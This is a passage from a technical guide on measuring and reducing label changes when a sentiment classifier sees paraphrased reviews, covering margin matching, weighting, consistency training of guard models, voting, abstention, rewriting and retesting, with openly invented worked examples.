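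Hua and colleagues also warn that a prompted model's label probabilities can be unreliable as margins. If the model would normally begin its answer with "The review is", the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the first word may be a poor guide to the label it would eventually write.

### Comparing sarcastic and plain reviews at equal margins

For the fourth check, the tester looks up the seed's margin and the readers' labels. The tester needs both because disputed texts can change label even when a model seems confident. Nakamura and colleagues gave seven models 64 versions of their instructions for each political science study, made by including or omitting each of six parts, such as the classification rules. For GPT-OSS-20B, in the studies where people agreed more, two versions chosen at random would give different labels for about 4% of the texts that all three people labelled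 alike and 17% of the others. All the other models except Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. These edits removed information instead of rewording it, so they show which texts are fragile but not how often a paraphrase would change their labels.

Margins can also explain a difference between groups. Suppose the pairwise change rate is 3% for plain reviews and 20% for sarcastic ones. Sarcasm may make the classifier react more strongly to rewording, or sarcastic reviews may just have smaller margins. To find out, the tester sorts the seeds of both groups into the same bands of margin. These results are invented:

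| Seed's margin | Share of plain seeds | Change rate, plain | Share of sarcastic seeds | Change rate, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 20% | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Large | 70% | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 3% | 100% | 20% |

If the plain reviews had the same mix of margins as the sarcastic ones, their change rate would be

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 11.5\%$$

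Smaller margins therefore account for 8.5 of the 17 percentage points between the groups, and the other 8.5 points remain when the groups have equal margins. If both groups had had the same rates within each band, margins would have explained the whole gap.

The remaining gap may exist because rewording changes the scores of sarcastic reviews more, which the tester can check by comparing the average change in raw score. It could also exist because the readers missed more invalid paraphrases of sarcastic reviews, or because sarcastic reviews have smaller margins even within a band. Narrower bands would reduce that last problem, but each would contain fewer reviews.

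Matching does not rule out sarcasm as a factor in the first 8.5 points, because conflicting cues may be why sarcastic reviews have small margins. The labels of these reviews really are less stable. The comparison separates two ways sarcasm could cause that instability, which call for different remedies.

### From a stress test to real reviews

To estimate the change rate for the reviews the shop actually receives, the tester weights each group by its share of them. If group $g$ has a change rate of $r_g$ and makes up a share $w_g$ of the reviews, the overall rate is

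$$r = \sum_g w_g r_g$$

Here are the results for change rates of 3%, 20% and 30%, first with equal numbers from each group and then with the shares in the shop's own reviews:

| Group | Change rate | Contribution in an even split | Share of real reviews | Contribution in real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 1.0 points | 80% | 2.4 points |
| Sarcastic | 20% | 6.7 points | 5% | 1.0 points |
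| Ambiguous | 30% | 10.0 points | 15% | 4.5 points |
| Total | | 17.7% | | 7.9% |

The even split more than doubles the rate and makes sarcasm look more important than it is for this shop. Among real reviews, sarcastic ones account for only an eighth of the changes, less than plain ones do, while ambiguous ones account for more than half.

To estimate the shares, people have to sort a random sample of real reviews into groups. With a sample of 500, a share of 15% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If 18% of reviews were ambiguous and 77% plain, the overall rate would be 8.7%. Each review must count in only one group, so there needs to be a rule for where to put an ambiguous review that may be sarcastic. Borderline reviews don't get their own group because they can also be plain, sarcastic or ambiguous.

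Weighting cannot correct for unrepresentative reviews within a group. If the tester picked the subtlest sarcastic reviews, or wrote new ones, the 20% would not apply to ordinary sarcasm. The 7.9% is an estimate of how often the label would change if one of the test's generators reworded a typical review, not of how often the classifier mislabels customers' reviews.

### Stable but wrong

The diagnosis above starts from a changed label, so it will miss a classifier that takes sarcastic reviews literally in every wording.

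A model can give the same answer to identical text every time and still be wrong. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models general knowledge questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.3. Mixtral 8x7B gave the same answer at least nine times for 99% of the questions, but that answer was wrong for 29% of all questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 98% and 18%.

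With two labels, the tester can divide the sarcastic reviews into those the classifier gets right in every wording, those it gets wrong in every wording, and those whose label changes. Suppose 100 sarcastic reviews split into 40, 35 and 25, giving an any-change rate of 25%. If a new version of the classifier also took the last 25 literally in every wording, the rate would fall to zero, but the classifier would be wrong about 60 reviews in every wording.

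A modest difference in accuracy can also look like a large difference in robustness. *FormInv*, a test of mathematical reasoning, found raw consistency rates from 50% to 82% across nine models, and attributes most of this spread to accuracy compounding over about six paraphrases. A model with an independent 89% chance of being right on each of six wordings would be right on all six about 50% of the time, while a model with a 97% chance on each would be right on all six about 83% of the time.

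### What to report

Published studies often leave out the details that a reader would need to repeat them. *OLAF* (2025) notes that studies using language models to label software engineering data sometimes omit the instructions, the model's version and settings such as temperature. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping logs of every request, configuration and output. For a paraphrase test, the report should state:

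- what the label describes, and which edits the tester allowed
- where the seeds came from, how the tester chose them, and how many belong to each group
- who or what wrote the paraphrases, with the full instructions, exact versions and number per seed
- how the tester checked the paraphrases, and how many each check removed from each group
- the classifier's exact version, instructions and settings, the dates of the runs, and whether the provider applies the temperature setting
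- how often identical text changed label
- the rule for reading labels from the output, and the number of missing answers and refusals
- the pairwise and any-change rates for each group, with confidence intervals that treat each paraphrase set as a unit
- accuracy on the seeds and on all wordings, and the share of sarcastic reviews that the classifier got wrong in every wording
- the results of the must-change tests
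- for any comparison between groups, the rates at equal margins
- for any overall rate, the weights and the sample they came from
- the number of changed labels the tester attributed to each cause, including those still unexplained
- the seeds, paraphrases, readers' labels and raw outputs, or the reason for withholding them

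## Reducing instability

The right remedy depends on the test results. A classifier that changes its label when a text is paraphrased needs different treatment from one that consistently labels sarcastic texts by their literal meaning.

| Remedy | Faults it can fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Labels that change with the wording | Checked paraphrases, computing time and a risk of lower accuracy |
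| More labelled examples | Errors in every wording | People's time to label reviews |
| Voting over paraphrases | Labels that change, if most wordings get the right one | Several paraphrases and classifications for every review |
| Abstention | Errors on reviews with low confidence | People's time to label the withheld reviews |
| Rewriting reviews before classifying them | Errors caused by style or sarcasm | A language-model call for every review, and the rewriter's own mistakes |

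The first two require a classifier that the shop can train. The others also work with a word-list tool or a commercial service, though abstention needs some measure of confidence.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a classifier to give similar scores to all the wordings of a text. Pinneri and Louizos used it on their six guard models, which had often changed their labels for answers they first judged unsafe. The procedure has five steps:

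1. A language model paraphrases each answer, and a judge discards paraphrases that seem to change the meaning.
2. The guard model gives each of the $n$ versions a safety score $p_i$.
3. A rule combines these scores into one target, $\hat{p}$.
4. Training adjusts the model to bring every score closer to the target.
5. The process repeats with the new scores, for four passes through the data.

The quantity that training reduces is the average distance from the target:

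$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

This method needs no human labels. It takes fairly little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. One graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory is enough for the models tested, which have up to 9 billion parameters.

When all the scores match, $L$ is zero even if they are all wrong, so what the model learns depends heavily on the target.

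### Why averaging made the models too lenient

Using the mean of the scores as the target usually produced the fewest label changes, but according to Pinneri and Louizos it did so by pushing scores towards "safe".

Suppose a classifier scores five versions of an answer 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.95, where a score below 0.5 means unsafe. It classifies three of them as unsafe, but the two high scores raise the mean to 0.54. Training the classifier with that mean as the target for all five versions teaches it to classify them all as safe.

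Sets like this were probably common among the answers that the models first judged unsafe. Before training, 59% to 80% of those answers had at least one paraphrase that was judged safe. Only 0.5% to 4.3% of the answers first judged safe had a paraphrase that was judged unsafe, so averaging could raise scores far more often than lower them. Some models stopped giving any answer a confidently unsafe score. Accuracy fell by about 1% on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers with human safety labels. Using the median instead of the mean also lowered accuracy.

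Pinneri and Louizos's alternative, the skew-aware target, follows the main cluster of scores and ignores a few outliers. It first converts each score to the raw scale, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It then finds the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, which divide the ordered values into four equal parts, and calculates Bowley's measure of skewness:

$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

A clearly positive $B$ means a few versions look much safer than the rest, so the target is a low percentile, such as the 25th. A clearly negative $B$ means a few look much less safe, so the target is a high percentile, such as the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is about the 40th percentile. In the example, the quartiles are −0.85, −0.41 and 1.73, so $B$ is 0.66.

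| Target | Value | Label it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | Safe |
| Median | 0.40 | Unsafe |
| Skew-aware | 0.30 | Unsafe |

The skew-aware rule still doesn't use any information about which label is correct. If a model wrongly scores four versions of a harmful answer as safe and correctly scores a fifth as unsafe, the rule treats the fifth score as the outlier.

### What the training achieved

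With the skew-aware target, accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five of the six models and fell by 0.1 for the other. The published average change rates fell by 45% to 81%. However, those averages give equal weight to confidently unsafe, mid-range and confidently safe answers, however few answers each group contains. Dividing the answers by their original label gives a less flattering picture. These are any-change rates:

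| Guard model | First judged unsafe: before | After | First judged safe: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

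After training, labels became more stable for answers first judged unsafe, but in five of the six models they became less stable for answers first judged safe. This matters because safe answers may have been much more common. If the smaller ShieldGemma model judged fewer than about 8% of answers unsafe, both before and after training, its overall any-change rate rose even though its published average fell by 81%.

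Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles the models had not seen in training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate. The change rate for confidently unsafe answers fell in all six models. For confidently safe answers, it rose in three models, from 6.5% to 10.0% and from 13.3% to 17.0% in the two LLaMA models, and from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite model. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the rewrites did not always keep the original meaning. One Shakespearean version turned a demand to exclude people from society into a question about whether to exclude them.

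### Adding labels to the training

Training for agreement alone can fail completely. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained this way learned to give the same answer, such as "Yes", to every question. The remedy was to add a second term that penalises wrong answers:

$$L = L_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda L_{\text{accuracy}}, \qquad L_{\text{accuracy}} = -\ln p_{\text{orig}}(y) - \ln p_{\text{para}}(y)$$

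Here $y$ is the correct label, $p_{\text{orig}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{para}}(y)$ are the classifier's scores for that label on the original text and its paraphrase, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If a classifier gave the label "positive" a score of 0.1 on both a positive review and its paraphrase, the consistency term would be zero but the accuracy term would be 4.6.

This collapse doesn't always happen. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded only consistency when training a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Accuracy rose on one set of questions and fell from 61% to 59% on another. But the shop already has readers' labels for its seeds, so it has little reason to risk rewarding consistency alone.

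Extra training for consistency may also have no benefit. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added a consistency penalty to a classifier whose ordinary training already grouped texts with the same label. Consistency went from 89.4% to 89.0% and accuracy from 91.6% to 90.9%. Both changes could be due to chance, but training took 3.4 times as long. The penalty used copies of texts altered by swapping, deleting and repeating words, so good paraphrases might have worked better.

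Choi trained three small language models to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. On general knowledge questions, all three became more consistent and more accurate. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, while Mistral 7B became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

The shop should include must-change pairs in the training data, with each text in a pair given its own label. Otherwise the classifier may learn to ignore small edits that should change the label. Chen, Ji and Evans found this trade-off with synonyms and antonyms.

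### Voting over several wordings

If the shop can't retrain its classifier, it can have a language model paraphrase each incoming review, classify every version and use the most common label. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) describes this approach for text classifiers. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) writes the vote over $k$ versions as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

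where the sum counts how many versions got label $c$. That paper breaks ties at random. The shop should send ties to a person instead, because random choices would make the labels less repeatable.

Suppose the classifier chooses between two labels and has an independent 80% chance of labelling each wording of a review correctly. Two wordings will get different labels 32% of the time. A majority vote over five wordings is right 94% of the time, and two such votes over separate sets of wordings differ 11% of the time. Real errors are less independent than this, so the improvement will be smaller.

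Voting makes things worse when most wordings get the wrong label. If each wording has a 40% chance of a correct label, a vote over five is right only 32% of the time. If the classifier takes a sarcastic review literally in every wording, all five votes are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 sarcastic reviews, 40 were always right, 35 were always wrong and 25 changed label. Voting could raise the number of correct labels to 65 at most, however many paraphrases were added.

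Voting often fails to improve accuracy. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of questions, comparing each model's most common answer across wordings with its answer to the original question. The vote was more accurate in 8 of the 52 combinations and less accurate in 39. Faulty paraphrases may explain part of the loss in accuracy, but the shop's paraphrases would have faults too, and nobody could check them before the classifier used them.

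Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, which is not a vote. The model writes several paraphrases of a question, then gives one answer with all of them in view. They report that this improved performance for six of seven models on a set of hard factual questions. The share of correct answers did rise for those six, but so did the share of wrong ones:

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Not attempted, before and after |
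|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2%, 12.3% | 39.5%, 68.2% | 51.3%, 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4%, 41.8% | 50.0%, 50.2% | 10.6%, 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9%, 18.4% | 25.5%, 18.9% | 53.6%, 62.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7%, 4.0% | 48.3%, 76.3% | 49.0%, 19.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly guessed more often. It was right on 19% of the questions it attempted before the change and 15% afterwards. A sentiment classifier that always gives a label can't improve by answering more often, so these results are weak evidence of whether self-paraphrasing would help the shop.

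Voting also takes a lot of computation. With four paraphrases, each review must be classified five times. Generating the paraphrases would add about a second per review at the speed Frank and Afli measured on a desktop graphics card.

### Withholding uncertain labels

With abstention, the classifier gives no label when its confidence is low, and a person labels the review instead. Shroff tested this on the 5,000 Yelp reviews by withholding the label whenever the winning score was below 0.6. This removed 700 reviews, or 14%, and accuracy rose from 82.2% on all the reviews to 88.9% on the rest.

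In these results, the classifier was wrong on roughly 410 of the 700 withheld reviews and roughly 480 of the 4,300 it labeled. People would therefore have to read 700 reviews to catch just under half of the errors.

The gain may be smaller on new reviews. Shroff chose the threshold at a dip in the distribution of confidence scores and measured the gain on the same reviews, and acknowledges that this may exaggerate it. The shop should choose its threshold on one set of reviews and measure accuracy on another. It should also choose a new threshold after retraining, which can change how closely confidence matches accuracy. When Pinneri and Louizos trained their guard models, the average gap between the two shrank for four of them but grew for both Granite models.

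Shroff also argues that the withheld reviews are truly ambiguous, because two language models asked to explain them usually found a reason, such as sarcasm or mixed opinions. Qwen found one in 99.3% of the reviews and Gemma in 83.4%, and the two agreed 83.0% of the time. But at those rates, unrelated judgements would also agree about 83% of the time. The paper also reports no comparison with reviews the classifier was confident about, where the models might have found just as many reasons.

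Prompted models may not provide scores, but a tester could measure their uncertainty by asking for the label several times. Shroff compared two such measures on 300 tweets from iSarcasm, calling them semantic entropy and MC-dropout disagreement. They predicted errors almost equally well, scoring 0.650 and 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shroff concludes that the two methods are interchangeable for short texts.

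The comparison can't support that conclusion, because both measures came from the same ten labels for each tweet. If $q_l$ is the share of the ten answers that gave label $l$, the two measures are

$$H = -\sum_l q_l \log_2 q_l \quad\text{and}\quad D = 1 - \max_l q_l$$

When the answers contain only two labels, $H$ and $D$ always rank tweets in the same order. An 8–2 split gives $H = 0.72$ and $D = 0.2$, and a 6–4 split gives 0.97 and 0.4. The rankings can differ only when a third label appears, as in a 6–2–2 split, which raises $H$ to 1.37 but leaves $D$ at 0.4. Real MC dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network and runs it several times, which Shroff did not do. Semantic entropy was designed to group differently worded answers by meaning, and one-word labels leave nothing to group. The near-equal scores were therefore almost guaranteed and are little evidence of how the two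 methods compare.

Neither kind of abstention will catch a classifier's confident errors. The RoBERTa classifier was only slightly less confident on sarcastic tweets than on others, so with a threshold of 0.6 it would still label most sarcastic tweets. Withholding labels when paraphrases disagree would catch the 25 sarcastic reviews whose labels change but miss the 35 that the classifier always gets wrong.

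### Rewriting reviews before classification

Another option is to have a language model turn each review into plainer text and classify only the new version. Bhargava and colleagues had GPT-3.5 remove the sarcasm from their human-labelled tweets about nuclear power, with instructions to keep the meaning and sentiment. The ranges below cover the three models they tested:

| Training tweets | Accuracy, original tweets | Accuracy, sarcasm removed | Gain in points |
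|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, labelled by software | 50.2% to 52.5% | 67.5% to 69.5% | 15.0 to 17.6 |
| Many topics | 41.3% to 48.0% | 47.3% to 52.6% | 4.6 to 6.8 |
| Nuclear power, labelled by people, plus altered copies | 76.7% to 81.9% | 79.3% to 84.2% | 1.2 to 2.7 |

The paper's abstract gives an improvement of "up to 21%", but the largest gain in its results is 17.6 points. The gain almost disappeared for models trained on human-labelled tweets. A separate sarcasm detector classified only 4% of the software-labelled nuclear tweets as sarcastic, compared with 35% of the tweets on many topics, so the models that gained most from rewriting had probably seen little sarcasm in training. This suggests that labelling some sarcastic reviews for training would be a better long-term solution for the shop.

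Removing sarcasm also moves the hardest part of the task to the rewriter. To turn "Great, a phone that needs charging before lunch" into a plain complaint, GPT-3.5 must first detect that the customer is unhappy. It could output that as a label instead. The shop should compare rewriting with this simpler option before paying for two models.

A rewriter that misreads the sarcasm makes the error harder to find. It might produce "This is a great phone, and I charge it before lunch", which the classifier would label positive with high confidence. This rewrite removes the conflicting cues that might have lowered the classifier's confidence, so abstention would be less likely to catch the mistake. Bhargava and colleagues do not report checking their sarcasm-free tweets, so the number of such errors is unknown.

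The opposite mistake, finding sarcasm in sincere praise, may do the shop more harm because most reviews are sincere. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews are sarcastic, and the classifier labels half of them correctly. If the rewriter interprets 90% of the sarcastic reviews correctly, the number of correct labels among them rises from 25 to 45. But if it also reverses the meaning of 2% of the 950 sincere reviews, and the classifier had labeled those 19 correctly, the net gain is only one correct label. In Bhargava and colleagues' collection, where 43% of the tweets were sarcastic, the same error rates would give a large improvement.

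The shop can limit the damage by classifying both the original and the rewritten version of each review, and having a person read any review whose two versions get different labels. This won't help if the classifier and the rewriter both take the sarcasm literally.

Bhargava and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase tweets written in fragments or broken English, choosing those on which only three or four of their seven labelling tools had agreed. At least five tools then agreed on the label for about 40% of the paraphrased tweets. The accuracy of the three language models rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, in the best case from 82% to 88%.

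However, these models were trained on the paraphrased tweets, and the tools supplied the labels. The result therefore shows that models can predict the tools' labels better when the text is tidier, not that an existing classifier would identify customers' opinions more accurately. Llama 3 rated over 98% of the paraphrases as keeping their meaning, but some added a tone. One headline about an arms race gained the phrase "warns the New York Times", and the researchers note that "warns" helps with sentiment analysis. If the original headline was neutral, the added word introduces an error.

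None of these rewriting experiments counted how often labels changed between different wordings of the same text. Rewriting would make labels more consistent only if the rewriter turned different wordings into similar text, and the shop would have to test whether it does.

### Retesting after a repair

A repaired classifier should be tested on reviews and paraphrases that were not used in the repair, because results on familiar texts can be misleading. Xu and colleagues retrained BERT on film reviews with single words replaced. They then measured how often inserting a word from its vocabulary left a text's label unchanged, whichever word it replaced. That rate rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 87.7% to 87.5%, so it would not have revealed the difference.

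Testing a classifier on new reviews is not enough if the same language model paraphrased both the training and test reviews, because the classifier may have adapted to that model's style. Pinneri and Louizos used one language model to paraphrase text for both training and their main tests, but they acknowledge this risk and recommend further tests with text written by people. Each of Choi's questions has one paraphrase from Gemini and one from Claude, so a tester could train a classifier on one model's paraphrases and test it on the other's.

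The shop should therefore set aside some labelled seeds and one generator before it starts any repair. Afterwards, it runs the old and new versions of the whole system on the same held-back material, including any voting, abstention or rewriting. These invented results compare two attempts at retraining:

| Measure | Before | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise change rate, generator used in training | 10% | 3% | 5% |
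| Pairwise change rate, unused generator | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| Pairwise change rate, human paraphrases | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Must-change pairs with both labels correct | 88% | 70% | 89% |
| Accuracy on all wordings | 86% | 84% | 88% |

The first attempt looks better on the familiar generator, but the improvement barely carries over to the others. The classifier also misses more edits that should change its label. The second attempt is the better choice if the differences are larger than their margins of error and if results for sarcastic and plain reviews, checked separately, don't get worse.

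If the shop abstains on some reviews, it should report how many. Otherwise, a system could appear to improve by withholding more labels. If the first attempt fails and the shop uses the results to design a second, the held-back reviews are no longer new, so the next retest needs fresh seeds and, if possible, another unused generator.
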